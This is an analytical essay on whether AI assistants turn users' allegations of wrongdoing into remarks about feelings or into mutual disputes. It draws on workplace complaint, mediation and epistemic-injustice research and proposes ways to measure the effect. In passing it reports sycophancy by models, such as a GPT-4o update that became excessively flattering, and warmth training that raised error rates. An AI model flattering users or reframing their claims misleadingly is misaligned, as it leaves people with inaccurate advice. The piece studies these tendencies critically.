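# Do Language Models Turn Allegations of Wrongdoing into Feelings or Disputes?

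## What it means to downgrade an allegation

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program that uses a large language model to reply to users' messages. Some users tell an assistant that an employer, a partner, a landlord or the police has wronged them. Such a message contains an allegation, which is a statement that a named or identifiable agent broke a moral, legal or professional norm. The assistant may respond to the allegation as stated, or replace it with a weaker kind of claim, such as a remark about the user's feelings. The replacement is a downgrade if nothing in the evidence gives a reason for the weaker claim.

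In an invented example, an employee writes, "My manager keeps changing my timesheets so that the company doesn't have to pay me overtime. I work about fifty hours a week and my payslips show forty. I want the missing pay. What should I do?"

Suppose an employee tells an assistant that their manager changed their recorded hours to avoid paying overtime. The assistant could keep the allegation: "If you qualify for overtime, changing your hours to avoid paying it breaks wage law. Save your payslips and your own record of hours, ask the company in writing for the missing pay, and file a complaint with the labor department if it refuses." It could also downgrade the allegation in one of two ways. A shift to feelings replaces "they did this to me" with "you feel hurt", as in "That sounds exhausting. It hurts to feel that nobody values your work. What could you do this week to look after yourself?"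 A shift to dispute turns one party's act into a conflict, misunderstanding or communication problem between two parties: "It sounds as if you and your manager remember your hours differently. A calm talk could clear this up." An assistant can also upgrade an allegation, treating an ambiguous or unfounded complaint as established wrongdoing: "Your manager is a criminal and the company is defrauding its whole staff. Your payslips prove it. Go to the police today." The employee's complaint has some basis, but this evidence doesn't support a claim of fraud against the whole staff.

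The accusation is ordinary. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Investigation recovers $60K for workers from Shell station operator in Memphis* is about an operator who paid cash bonuses instead of overtime and persuaded workers to sign altered time records.

### The parts of an allegation

Philosophers have given accusation less attention than one might expect. Bergstra and Düwell (2021) proposed an "Accusation Theory" because they thought the concepts for describing accusations were missing. Five parts are enough for comparing replies: the act, the agent blamed for it, the person harmed, the norm broken, and the remedy. The first two appear in Castor's *Accusatory Discourse* (2015), where an accusation labels and assesses an act and thereby blames an agent. *Reverse-Engineering Blame*, a philosophy paper on what people do when they blame, lists accusing someone, demanding an explanation, and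 asking for an apology or compensation. It points out that each of these moves invites some responses and makes others inappropriate, so a request for missing pay invites an answer about pay.

| Part | Charge kept | Shift to feelings | Shift to dispute | Upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The manager, for the company | Missing | The manager, as one of two parties | The manager and the company |
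| Act | Changing recorded hours | Missing | Two memories that differ | Defrauding the whole staff |
| Person harmed | The employee | The employee, as someone in distress | Nobody in particular | The employee and all colleagues |
| Norm | Overtime law | Missing | Missing | Criminal law |
| Remedy | The missing pay | Rest and self-care | A conversation | Arrest or prosecution |

The shift to feelings loses the most because it keeps only the aftermath. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models revise their beliefs as evidence accumulates, labels emotional states in stories of conflict as "outcome", meaning things that happened because of what somebody did. By that scheme, a reply about distress alone includes the outcome but leaves out the act that caused it.

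The dispute reply is harder to fault because it still mentions the manager and the hours, but it leaves out what the manager allegedly did and the norm that this would have broken. Some complaints really are disputes. If the employee and the manager disagreed about whether answering the phone at lunch counts as work, "you see this differently" would be accurate. The problem arises when a model is just as even-handed about facts that evidence has settled. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) found an extreme form of this, in which users who asked for "both sides" of documented atrocities often got a false equivalence.

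A model can also weaken part of an allegation by offering a defence on the accused's behalf. *BayesBench* classifies these defences using Scott and Lyman's 1968 distinction between excuses and justifications. An excuse concedes that the act looks bad but denies full responsibility for it. "Perhaps your manager didn't know you had stayed late" is an excuse, and it weakens the link between the manager and the act. A justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was wrong. "Managers are allowed to correct timesheets" is a justification, and it removes the norm from the allegation. Scott and Lyman were describing how people explain their own conduct, so when an assistant offers such an account for someone who is absent, we need to ask whether anything in the message supports it.

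Wording can also downgrade an allegation through agent deletion, which keeps the harm but drops the person or body that caused it, as in "unpaid overtime is stressful" or "there seem to be discrepancies in your timesheets". *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), a study of research writing about AI in universities, used search rules that picked out 800 passive constructions, 780 of them with no agent, and 1,152 nouns such as "governance" and "verification" that stand in for somebody's duty. The study treats these counts as rough, and because its texts are academic papers, the counts don't measure how often assistants write this way. They do show that writers omit the agent even when they have nobody to protect. The omission matters more when the subject is violence. *Language and Violence* (Coates and Wade, 2007) analysed accounts by a perpetrator, a psychiatrist, a judge, a government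 minister and a therapist, and found wording that concealed violence and obscured the perpetrator's responsibility.

The timesheet message involves two agents, the manager and the company. Business Management Daily's *Altering employee time sheets can mean personal liability* recounts a case in which employees of SelfPride, a nonprofit running homes for disabled people, complained that managers routinely cut hours from their timesheets. The managers made the changes and the organisation kept the wages. A reply that blames a rogue manager and leaves out the company therefore names only one of the two agents.

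The upgrade adds a claim about the manager's purpose, which needs its own evidence. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labor finds Facades Inc. falsified payroll records* (2021), the firm paid ordinary rates for overtime hours and hid the payments in its registers as "reimbursements". The department recovered $87,360 in back wages for 28 employees. It also assessed a $19,516 penalty for wilfulness, which in US wage law means that the employer knew its conduct was prohibited or recklessly disregarded the question. Underpayment and wilfulness are separate findings. The employee in the example has payslips that bear on underpayment but, so far, only their own word about the manager's purpose. The upgraded reply also sends the employee to the police, when they had asked for money.

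### What looks like downgrading and is not

Downgrading an allegation changes its content, while warranted softening only weakens the wording where the evidence justifies it, usually with "alleged." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* distinguishes an utterance's content from its force, which can vary while the content stays the same. For example, "You allege that your manager changed your timesheets to avoid paying overtime" commits the assistant to less than a flat assertion would, but keeps every part of the charge.

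The right wording is harder to choose when the evidence changes. Suppose the employee adds that the labor department has since found that the company falsified its records. "Alleged falsification" was accurate before that finding but is now a downgrade, because there is no longer a reason for the caution. But if the finding names only the company, and nobody has established which manager typed in the changes, "alleged" is still right for the manager's role, even in a sentence that states the company's falsification as fact.

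It is also legitimate for a model to ask for facts before judging, and developers encourage it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists, among OpenAI's rules for its models, a guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. A model could sensibly ask the employee whether they ever agreed to let the company edit their hours. But JD Supra's *Recordkeeping Violations Spell A Real Problem For Employers* describes a case in which supervisors at the Sheraton Vistana Resort directed staff to sign such an authorisation, then altered the records to show lunch breaks that the staff had worked through. The company owed 275 employees $372,183. An employee there would truthfully have answered yes, and a model that took this as the end of the matter would have mistaken part of the scheme for a defence. Whether the exchange ends in a downgrade depends on what the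 model does with the answer, which a test that stops after a single reply cannot show.

A reply can express sympathy without downgrading the allegation. "That would make anyone angry, and changing your hours to avoid overtime is against the law" acknowledges an emotion and keeps the allegation intact. A harder case is a user who writes, "He changed my timesheets again. I'm not going to report it, I just need to vent." Harris, Fogal and Moss observe that one sentence, "He should be here by now", can assert a fact, assign blame or lodge a formal complaint, and the sentence about the timesheets can do the same. This user hasn't asked for a remedy, so a reply can leave one out and discuss the feelings at length without downgrading the allegation. It becomes a downgrade if it also omits the act, for example by restating "he changed my timesheets" as "you feel unappreciated".

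### How an assistant is built

An assistant's manner comes from several stages of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the first, pre-training, in which developers expose a neural network to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. A language model learns to predict text this way and, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, reproduces the patterns in its data indiscriminately. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of instructions and suitable answers. Human annotators then rank several of its answers to the same prompt, and developers build a reward model that predicts such rankings. They use it in reinforcement learning to make answers like the preferred ones much more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly from the rankings.

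Developers also write rules for behaviour and train their models towards them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out what Anthropic wants from its Claude models. It counts selective emphasis and misleading framing as deception, but lets the model choose compassionately what to stress when someone is grieving. It rejects "empty validation" and asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". It also asks for balance and neutral terms on political subjects, and names defamation among the matters that need delicate handling. OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, contain defaults on objectivity and against sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy), and set a conversational style that OpenAI summarises as "warm, empathetic, and helpful".

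A model may not follow its developer's written rules. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach the opposite, and cannot cover every situation, and a model may apply what it learned to new situations in unintended ways. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' rules, cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic despite the rule against sycophancy.

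Downgrading could enter at several points in a model's development. The training text includes writing by personnel departments and mediators, who were recasting complaints as feelings or disputes long before chatbots existed. Annotators may prefer a soothing answer to a blunt one. A model may also apply a rule about balance, written for political argument, to a complaint about payroll. These causes are conjecture, and the nearest experiment supports only part of the explanation. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that after models were trained to sound warmer, their error rates rose by 7.43 percentage points on plain questions and by 8.87 points when the user also expressed an emotion. The experiment did not check whether replies left out the person accused of wrongdoing.

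### Three questions and the evidence for each

Whether models turn allegations into feelings or disputes is three separate questions, and no published study has yet examined all three in assistants' replies.

To find out whether models downgrade allegations, a researcher needs actual replies to messages whose supporting evidence is known, and must check which parts of each allegation survive in the reply. Counting words is easier. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) used a second model to read replies about interpersonal conflicts and count the punitive words aimed at the aggressor (such as "unacceptable"), the therapeutic ones ("insecure", "communication style") and the hedges ("perhaps"). A high therapeutic count with a low punitive one would suggest downgrading but not prove it. A word count would flag the hedge in "Your manager changed your hours, so perhaps write to payroll", even though that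 reply keeps the agent and the act, and would find nothing suspicious in "The hours on your payslip don't match yours", even though that reply leaves out the manager. Checking each part of the allegation avoids both errors.

Is it systematic? One bad reply proves that downgrading can happen, and a thousand bad replies among millions might be noise. "Systematic" here means more frequent than in competent human replies to the same messages, and more frequent than the opposite error. Let *D* be the share of well-supported allegations that a model downgrades, *H* the share that competent people, say employment advisers, downgrade when they answer the same messages, and *U* the share of ambiguous or unfounded complaints that the model upgrades. The claim then requires both

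*D* > *H* and *D* > *U*.

Suppose a model downgrades 20% of sound allegations and upgrades 30% of weak complaints, while the advisers downgrade 19% of sound allegations. The model would treat sound allegations about as well as the advisers do, and its larger fault would be credulity, which the 20% figure alone would not show. This outcome is plausible because sycophancy pushes a model towards agreeing with whoever is complaining. Comparing *D* with *U* is the less reliable of the two comparisons, since the rates come from different sets of messages. A researcher who picks very obvious allegations and very tempting unfounded complaints will lower *D* and raise *U* without learning much about the model.

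Does it favour institutions? The relevant figure is the institutional gap, the difference in downgrade rate between allegations against institutions and matching allegations against private individuals:

*G* = *D*(institutions) − *D*(individuals).

If a model downgraded 30% of the former and 20% of the latter, the gap would be ten percentage points. Measuring this gap requires matched pairs, meaning two test texts that are identical except for one feature, here the identity of the accused. For example, "The hotel I clean for changes my timesheets" can be paired with "the woman whose house I clean changes my timesheets", because the act, the loss and the request are the same. But changing the accused can also change which law applies or how likely an innocent mistake is, and a model that responds to those differences is not showing favour.

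The gap could also be negative, since a model trained to be careful about defamation might protect a private person more than a hotel chain. A positive gap would show who benefits but not why. A model trained on many grievance procedures might steer complaints about companies into them without any preference for companies. The effect on an employee whose missing pay has become a "payroll concern" would be the same in either case.

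## How workplaces, mediators and courts recast complaints

Most medium and large American employers run their own procedure for discrimination complaints. According to Dobbin and Kalev, sociologists at Harvard and Tel Aviv University, more than 70% had one by 1998, and more than 90% had one for harassment. A complaint made through these procedures is an allegation, because the employee accuses someone of breaking civil rights law. Researchers have studied what happens to complaints in these procedures, in mediation sessions and in lower courts.

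### From discrimination to a management problem

Edelman, Erlanger and Lande (1991), in *Employers' Handling of Discrimination Complaints*, interviewed complaint handlers at ten large employers in two Midwestern counties, including a bank, a college, two hospitals and a bottling company. Each handler had dealt with at least five discrimination complaints in the job. Nine of the ten said a major reason for having a complaint procedure was to stay out of court. All ten also thought attending to discrimination was good management, and one compared repairing working relationships to recycling.

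The change began with the legal standard. A court hearing a discrimination case asks whether the employer meant to treat someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex, or whether a practice harms a protected group without serving a legitimate business need. None of the ten handlers applied either test. They thought the law required fair treatment in general, which for most meant things like consistent rules and a chance to be heard. Only three said fairness meant consistency with the law. One handler called the law "definitely a factor" but couldn't think of a case whose outcome it had affected.

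Without the legal test, the handlers looked for any problem they could correct, whether or not anybody had discriminated. They generally believed that most complaints pointed to a real problem, but that it was usually bad management, a clash of personalities or the employee's own difficulties. If they blamed bad management, they corrected it. If they saw a clash, they often moved the employee elsewhere in the company so that the two people's "paths don't cross", usually without finding anyone at fault. One handler tried to divert employees with personal problems to the company's assistance programme.

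No employer paid money to a complainant. Nine of the handlers had disciplined someone, though the severity varied. One employer dismissed people in three cases out of ten, while another dismissed people in two out of ninety and imposed other discipline in only three more. Even when a handler upheld a charge, other employees might not be told about it. One company dismissed a man for sexual harassment but, to protect his privacy, told employees only that he no longer worked there.

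Some of this reinterpretation had a basis in the evidence. In one case an employee alleged sexual harassment. The handler concluded that harassment "had nothing to do with it", since the accused man was "putting down everybody", and brought in a psychologist to teach the group to work as a team. If the man did insult men and women alike, the handler had a reason to drop the claim of sex discrimination. But the evidence still pointed to one man's behavior, and the handler treated the whole group as the problem, including the people the man had insulted.

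Another handler, with less excuse, recast the complaint of a disabled employee who had asked for an adjustment to the job and received no timely answer. The handler found that managers had given everyone in the area poor assignments, and described the employee as "just an extreme example of a poor management decision". That finding doesn't answer the complaint, because an employer owes the adjustment to the disabled employee in particular, however badly it treats everyone else.

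The handlers used language that reduced complaints to both disputes and feelings. Most spoke of employees' "problems" rather than their rights. They talked about "personality clashes" and "improving communication". They also described mediation as a chance to "dump the load" or "grieve", and one called it therapy.

Edelman and colleagues couldn't independently check which complaints were true, so their interviews show how handlers recast complaints but not how often they did so wrongly. The sample is small, and the handlers were describing their own work. Their self-reporting may even strengthen the finding, since they had good reason to appear careful about civil rights and still said they didn't decide cases by civil rights law. *Internal Dispute Resolution* (1993), the article that followed, adds in the handlers' favour that folding the law into management may extend its reach, even as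 it plays down discrimination. For example, an employee with no case in court could still get a bad supervisor retrained.

### How a claim can go backwards

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, offer a theory of why such relabelling matters. They describe three steps towards a dispute: naming (recognising an experience as an injury), blaming (holding someone else at fault for it) and claiming (taking the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy). The claim becomes a dispute if the other side refuses it, wholly or in part. Their example is a shipyard worker who takes it for granted that ten years of installing insulation will leave him short of breath. He names the injury when he comes to see his shortness of breath as a medical problem, asbestosis. He blames when he holds his employer or the manufacturer responsible, and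 he claims when he asks one of them for compensation.

A dispute in this sense still has someone who made a claim and someone who rejected it, whereas a shift to dispute recasts the complaint as a mutual misunderstanding.

People can also move backward through these steps, and the two downgrades cause this in different ways. The employee with the altered timesheets has already named the injury and blamed the manager, and wants help with a claim. A reply about how hurt they must feel acknowledges the injury but drops the blame, which leaves them like the shipyard worker when he knew he was ill but held nobody responsible. If the reply instead describes two people who remember the hours differently, it divides the blame between them, and an employee who accepts half of it will find it harder to ask for back pay than for a friendly talk.

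The choice of procedure can change how people assign blame. Felstiner and colleagues argue that counselling may remove a dispute's moral content and diffuse responsibility, while litigation may sharpen the blame. A successful lawsuit usually ends in an order to the adversary, whereas successful psychotherapy may end in a change in the client.

Self-interest can lead professionals to play a complaint down or to escalate it. In research by Stewart Macaulay, cited by Felstiner and colleagues, lawyers typically persuaded consumers with faulty products that their complaints weren't serious, had no remedy or weren't worth pursuing. Some were reluctant to press a claim for fear of offending businesses that might become clients. Some divorce lawyers, however, recommended lawsuits that would earn them a substantial fee.

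Stating an allegation publicly can prompt other people to come forward. After a woman described on a Chicago television programme how she had won damages from the police for a strip search during a routine traffic stop, hundreds of women called the station with similar stories. The company that dismissed a harasser without saying why did not give its other employees that prompt.

### Legal, moral and therapeutic talk

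Complaints can be downgraded even in lower courts, where people go to make an accusation formally. In *Culture, Power, and the Discourse of Law* (1992), the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry drew on four years of research in two New England towns to describe three ways of talking about a problem. Legal talk concerns rights and evidence, moral talk concerns what neighbours and relatives owe one another, and therapeutic talk borrows from the helping professions. People arrived with complaints in legal terms, and in most of the cases Merry observed, mediators recast them in moral or therapeutic terms.

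Fred, a machinist, charged three students in the flat above him with disturbing the peace. The students replied that they were quiet by dormitory standards and that the building was old, with paper-thin walls. The students asked how strong their case was, but the mediators refused to say, explaining that they did not judge. They did keep interpreting Fred's complaint, telling the students that he wanted to feel that they were considering his feelings and that he might feel better if he had some say. Two of the students left for work, and the one who stayed came to agree that this was "a moral thing" rather than a matter of law. He accepted an agreement stating that the students now knew of the problem and would "continue to be considerate". The mediators then told Fred that the two sides had different lifestyles and that "the problem is communication".

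Nobody had shown that the students broke the law, so treating the noise as a disagreement may have been fair. The mediators' method is harder to defend. They had agreed in private that Fred was "kind of an oddball", and they won the student over by treating Fred's complaint about noise as a fact about his temperament. The word "continue" in the agreement also implied that the students had been considerate all along, which Fred denied.

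In a more alarming case, a woman told the court clerk that a neighbour and the neighbour's friends were threatening her and carrying knives, and that she feared for her life. The clerk put an extra police watch on her house for the weekend. On Monday the clerk learned that the woman's father had been harassing the neighbour, that she pounded on the ceiling with a broom, that the families fought over who cleaned the stairs, and that she had a bad record with the welfare office. The clerk decided that she wasn't an innocent victim in danger and sent the case to mediation. Her father's conduct suggests that the hostility ran both ways, but her welfare record has no bearing on whether anyone carried knives, and nothing Merry reports disproves the threats. The clerk could have found fault with both families and still handled the complaint as one about threats.

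Courts can also do the opposite and treat more complaints as legal wrongs. In the Hawaiian town that Merry studied next, courts had for more than a century dealt only with the most serious domestic violence. That changed in the 1980s with a feminist movement, a new family court and a law requiring 48 hours in jail for people convicted of abusing a household member, and the number of cases rose steeply. People had once told women, "You made your bed, now you have to lie in it," but leaders of the movement encouraged women to see the violence as a violation of their rights.

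### When the complaint is about violence

Merry describes the shift but does not measure how often it happens. Cobb measured this in *The Domestication of Violence in Mediation* (1997), using 30 taped sessions from five New England mediation centres. Courts had referred 26 of the cases. Cobb looked for stories of violence, in which speakers describe weapons and wounds, the loss of their own voice and their attempts to stop the pain, and then checked whether the talk moved from rights to needs. A claim of right involves a victim and a victimiser who broke an obligation, while talk of needs involves two people who each want something, and the task is to find an arrangement that suits both. Cobb calls the move from rights to needs "domestication" and found it in 80% of the sessions where stories of violence came up.

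That percentage is based on at most eighteen sessions, since restraining orders were already in place in nine of the 30 and Cobb reports that half of the cases containing violence had one. Still, the orders make the finding more troubling, because they mean a court had already treated the danger as a legal matter, even though a restraining order doesn't prove guilt.

Cobb traces the pattern to the ethic of mediation, which requires a mediator to treat every party's moral outlook as legitimate. Calling one party a victim would break that rule. The mediators didn't intend to hide violence, and in all 15 of Cobb's interviews they named "empowerment" as the most significant result of their work. Victims sometimes minimize the violence themselves, as in Cobb's example, "It was only a bruise; he did not mean to hurt me." A message to an assistant may therefore already understate the wrongdoing.

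Coates and Wade's 2007 analysis of individual phrases distinguishes four effects that wording can have on an account of violence. The examples here are invented.

| Effect of the wording | Plain account | Reworded account |
|---|---|---|
| Conceals the violence | "He punched her." | "There was a domestic incident." |
| Obscures the perpetrator's responsibility | "He smashed her phone so that she couldn't call anyone." | "He lost control of his temper." |
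| Conceals the victim's resistance | "She locked the door and rang her sister." | "She put up with it for years." |
| Blames or pathologises the victim | "He threatened to hurt her if she left." | "Her low self-esteem kept her with him." |

Wording that presents violence as mutual can have the first two effects at once. "They came to blows" turns "he hit her" into something two people did together, with no attacker. "An abusive relationship" goes further and attributes the abuse to the relationship itself.

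A researcher who checks a reply only for the five parts of an allegation would not notice if it left out the person's resistance. This omission happens outside violent cases too. Suppose the employee has written to payroll twice about the missing hours, and an assistant replies, "Have you thought about raising this with them?" This reply implies that the employee hasn't objected, even if it doesn't deny any part of the allegation.

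### What the defence of informal resolution covers

People who run informal procedures can make a serious case that formal ones serve complainants badly. Edelman and colleagues cite a count in which plaintiffs won only 21% of job discrimination cases in federal district courts between 1978 and 1985. Six of the ten complaint handlers, by contrast, usually finished a case within two weeks.

Formal grievance systems inside companies can also do harm. Dobbin and Kalev report that half of the roughly 80,000 discrimination and harassment complaints that reach the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission each year include a charge of retaliation. They summarise this as half of complaints leading to retaliation. That is an overstatement, because a charge doesn't establish that retaliation happened, and people who go to a federal agency may not be typical of those who complain. Their better evidence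 comes from large surveys, in which women who filed harassment complaints had worse health and careers than women who experienced similar harassment and didn't complain. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but anyone advising a complainant should take the risk seriously. An assistant can warn the user about retaliation without calling the harassment a misunderstanding.

The US Postal Service started REDRESS, a much-studied mediation programme, in 1994 after settling a class action over race discrimination. According to *Mediation at Work* (Bingham, 2003), employees choose whether to take part, supervisors must attend, and the outside mediators may not assess the merits even if the participants ask them to. More than 90% of participants were satisfied with the process, and 64% of employees and 69% of supervisors were satisfied with the outcome. Both employees and supervisors reported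 that supervisors apologised in about 30% of cases. Formal discrimination complaints fell from about 14,000 in 1997 to under 10,000 in 2002, and the fall in each district coincided with the programme's arrival there.

The Postal Service paid for the mediators and part of the research, but the larger problem is that formal complaints would fall whether mediation resolved people's grievances or mediators talked people out of them. Satisfaction surveys can't show which happened. Felstiner and colleagues had warned that researchers who question people only at the end of a procedure can't judge the result independently unless they know the original complaint, because a dispute can change along the way and the new version can replace the original.

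Some REDRESS cases nonetheless show that the accused can answer for their conduct in mediation. Bingham reprints a *New York Times* article about a supervisor who called his mail carriers by numbers. One complained that this was demeaning, and in mediation the supervisor said he hadn't known it offended people and would stop immediately. In another case, black postal workers in Florida accused a white postmaster of making racist remarks and sought his dismissal. He wasn't dismissed, but he apologised, wrote a cheque to the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and joined the Postal Service's diversity committee.

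The defence therefore justifies only the choice of procedure. Informal resolution is quicker, cheaper and less adversarial, and it has these advantages even if nobody redescribes what happened. A mediator could object that some redescription is necessary to reach agreement. One of Fred's neighbours refused to sign an early draft because it would mean "admitting we have done wrong", and claims about needs leave more room for compromise than claims about rights. This is a fair reason for a mediator to take no position on who is right. But saying "the problem is communication" does take a position, and it favours the accused.

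The objection also depends on both parties being present. An assistant answering an employee doesn't have to keep a supervisor in the discussion or get an agreement signed. It has heard only one side, so it has reason to write "alleged" but not to invent the other side's version. Suggesting a conversation is not always good advice either. Dobbin and Kalev, who favour alternatives to formal grievances, caution that mediation and arbitration may not suit cases where one side has far more power or where dismissal is the only reasonable remedy.

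### What models might inherit

None of this research involved language models. They may learn to recast complaints in the same way from the personnel policies, mediation guides and self-help books in their training text, but this is still a hypothesis. Complaint handlers do it to avoid lawsuits and mediators do it to reach an agreement, while a model might use the same words merely because they tend to come next in similar text.

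There are reasons to doubt that language models learned to recast complaints from these institutions. The interviews and taped sessions record private conversations, few of which are likely to be in a training set. Published personnel policies may use more legalistic language than the people who apply them. Training text also includes court judgments, union leaflets, investigative journalism and feminist writing about domestic violence, much of which states accusations plainly. Post-training could then strengthen or weaken whatever the model had learned.

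If the hypothesis is right, a message's vocabulary should affect the response even when the facts stay the same. For example, "I've raised a grievance with HR about my altered hours" should prompt more talk of communication than "I'm filing a wage claim about my altered hours". The institutional gap would then come partly from the way people write about workplaces, and it should shrink when a researcher removes the personnel vocabulary from the messages. If it didn't shrink, some other cause would be more likely, such as caution about defaming a company.

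A researcher who compares a model with personnel officers may find that it downgrades no more allegations than they do and conclude that nothing is wrong, when the model has learned their habit. Employment lawyers or union advisers might set a stricter standard, although the consumer lawyers Macaulay studied also downgraded complaints.

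## Is a downgraded allegation an epistemic injustice?

An epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone as a knower, a person who can find things out and tell them to others. The idea might explain what is wrong with a downgrade apart from any practical loss. Suppose the employee with the altered timesheets ignores the assistant's advice about self-care, files a wage claim and gets the money. They have no measurable loss, yet they could fairly complain that the assistant didn't take in what they told it. Whether the downgrade is an epistemic injustice depends on the account one uses, and neither of the two best-known kinds fits it well.

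### Disbelief and missing concepts

The philosopher Miranda Fricker named epistemic injustice, though Black feminist scholars had explored similar ideas before her. The first kind she describes, testimonial injustice, is giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, introduces it with a scene from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. His father, Herbert Greenleaf, answers, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." Fricker allows that Greenleaf may mean well, since he can see that Marge is under strain and wants her to be more objective. But he still silences her by relying on a stereotype of women as intuitive rather than rational.

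Greenleaf's reply resembles a shift to feelings because it turns a claim about Ripley into a remark about Marge. But Greenleaf thinks Marge is wrong, whereas an assistant that writes "It hurts to feel that nobody values your work" hasn't called the employee wrong about anything. It fully accepts that the employee feels hurt, although the employee didn't bring up their feelings.

Fricker's other well-known case is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a black man whom a white woman has falsely accused of rape. The accused is the victim of testimonial injustice here, and the jury's mistake is to believe his accuser. The concept therefore gives no general reason to side with accusers, and an assistant that upgrades a weak accusation could contribute to a testimonial injustice.

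Her second kind, hermeneutical injustice, arises when a gap in shared concepts keeps people from understanding or conveying what was done to them. The central example, which Fricker (2006) used when she first described it, is Carmita Wood, who worked in Cornell University's department of nuclear physics in the 1970s. A professor harassed her until she left the job. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she couldn't explain why she had left. She said her reasons were personal, and her claim failed. The women who took up her case decided to hold a public meeting about such behaviour, and when they needed a name for it to put in the advertisement, one of them suggested "sexual harassment".

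"Personal reasons" leaves out the professor and everything he did. It reads like a downgrade that Wood had to make herself because she had no better words. The employee with the timesheets could use the established term "wage theft", and the message is clear even without it. Current language models can define the term too. In a hermeneutical injustice, by contrast, the hearer may try in earnest to understand and fail for lack of the concept, according to Fricker (2017) in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*. The employee is closer to what Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, calls hermeneutical dissent, in which a marginalised group has already produced its own concepts. Critics have argued that Fricker's account overlooks this situation.

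Some users do have Wood's problem. Someone might write, "My husband keeps my bank card and gives me an allowance, and I feel like a child." If an assistant discusses only the childish feeling, the user may never learn the term "economic abuse." The assistant would have missed a chance to teach the user a concept, but it wouldn't clearly have downgraded an allegation, since the user hasn't accused the husband of anything. Offering the term is also risky, because the couple may have agreed on the arrangement to deal with a gambling debt. An assistant can explain what economic abuse is and ask how the arrangement came about.

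### Accusations received as something weaker

Discursive injustice, which Quill Kukla describes in *Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice* (2014), fits a downgraded allegation better. People perform acts by speaking, such as ordering, promising and accusing, and which act a speaker performs depends partly on how others take it. Discursive injustice occurs when members of a disadvantaged group are entitled to perform a certain kind of speech act and follow the usual conventions for it, but others' responses systematically turn it into a different act that weakens the speakers' position. In one example, a manager named Celia gives orders to her workers, who treat them as requests. They may still do what she says, but as a favour for which she ought to thank them.

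Another of Kukla's examples is very nearly a shift to feelings. When a woman says that her boss is inappropriately flirtatious, she is making a claim about the world, which her listeners should either accept or challenge with reasons. Kukla observes that they often respond as if she had said something more like "ouch".

Nobody can contradict an "ouch", but Kukla points out a drawback for the speaker. Two contradictory expressions of feeling can both be legitimate, whereas two contradictory assertions can't. If the employee says that the manager cut the recorded hours and the manager denies it, one of them is wrong, and somebody can check the records. Once an assistant has turned the employee's claim into a feeling, the employee's hurt and the manager's sense of having done nothing wrong can both be "valid", and there is nothing left to check. Turning an allegation into a feeling can therefore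 make it easier to go on to treat it as a dispute.

Emotion words can also end a conversation about wrongdoing without any argument. Campbell (1994), in *Being Dismissed*, examines "bitterness", "sentimentality" and "emotionality" as terms that describe how people express themselves and imply that others can stop taking them seriously. Burrow (2005), in *The Political Structure of Emotion*, develops the case of someone who answers an angry person with "You're just bitter". The reply changes the topic to the angry person's state of mind without disputing anything they said. Burrow compares this to a tactic of emotional abusers, who divert attention from an issue to the way the other person raised it. She advises against defending one's anger to someone who does this, because the defence accepts the change of topic. By her reasoning, a user who tells an assistant "I'm not exhausted, I'm furious"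 is still discussing their mood, and would return to the complaint by saying "I asked about my missing pay".

Campbell and Burrow write about hostile language, and they describe dismissal as a political strategy for controlling people. But an assistant's emotional vocabulary is usually kind, and it would be far-fetched to find a strategy of control in "That sounds exhausting." Still, the kindness may make the change of topic harder to resist, since objecting to sympathy can feel rude.

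Some emotion words keep the accusation. *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018) contrasts anger with disappointment. If I'm disappointed that you betrayed me, I wish you hadn't, but if I'm angry, I imply that you shouldn't have. Anger presents its object as a moral violation, so it is apt, or fitting, only if there really was one. The angry person must also know about the violation, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it. Someone who says "You're right to be angry with your manager" is therefore committed to the view that the manager did something wrong, while someone who says "You feel hurt" isn't committed to any view about the manager.

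"Your anger is valid", a common phrase in therapy, falls between these two. It can mean that the anger is justified, or only that people in this position tend to get angry. On the second reading, the listener explains what caused the anger and stops asking whether it is justified, which Srinivasan describes as a move from the space of reasons to the space of causes. Her examples are crude dismissals, such as a misogynist calling a woman shrill, but a gentle explanation that cites stress and poor sleep makes the same move.

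Srinivasan mainly argues against the advice that people shouldn't get angry because anger only makes things worse. She grants that this is often true, but objects that such advice makes the violation seem like "just a practical problem to be solved" and makes the victim responsible for solving it. Someone who has to choose between fitting anger and their own interests suffers a further wrong, which she calls affective injustice. Assistants often have good reason to give such advice, since an abusive email to payroll could damage an employee's claim. They can give it without downplaying the accusation, for instance by writing, "Keep the email factual so that the company has to answer for the missing pay and can't make your tone the issue."

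Anger can still mislead people about what happened. In *The Aptness of Anger*, an interview (Srinivasan and Law, 2025), Srinivasan gives the example of people who suffer real economic insecurity and mistakenly blame migrants for it. *Reframing Affective Injustice* goes further and doubts that anger can be apt at all, calling it "morally ambivalent", though perhaps permissible and useful. An assistant can state what the manager allegedly did and let the user decide how angry to be, without settling this disagreement.

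### Epistemic injustice in writing about AI

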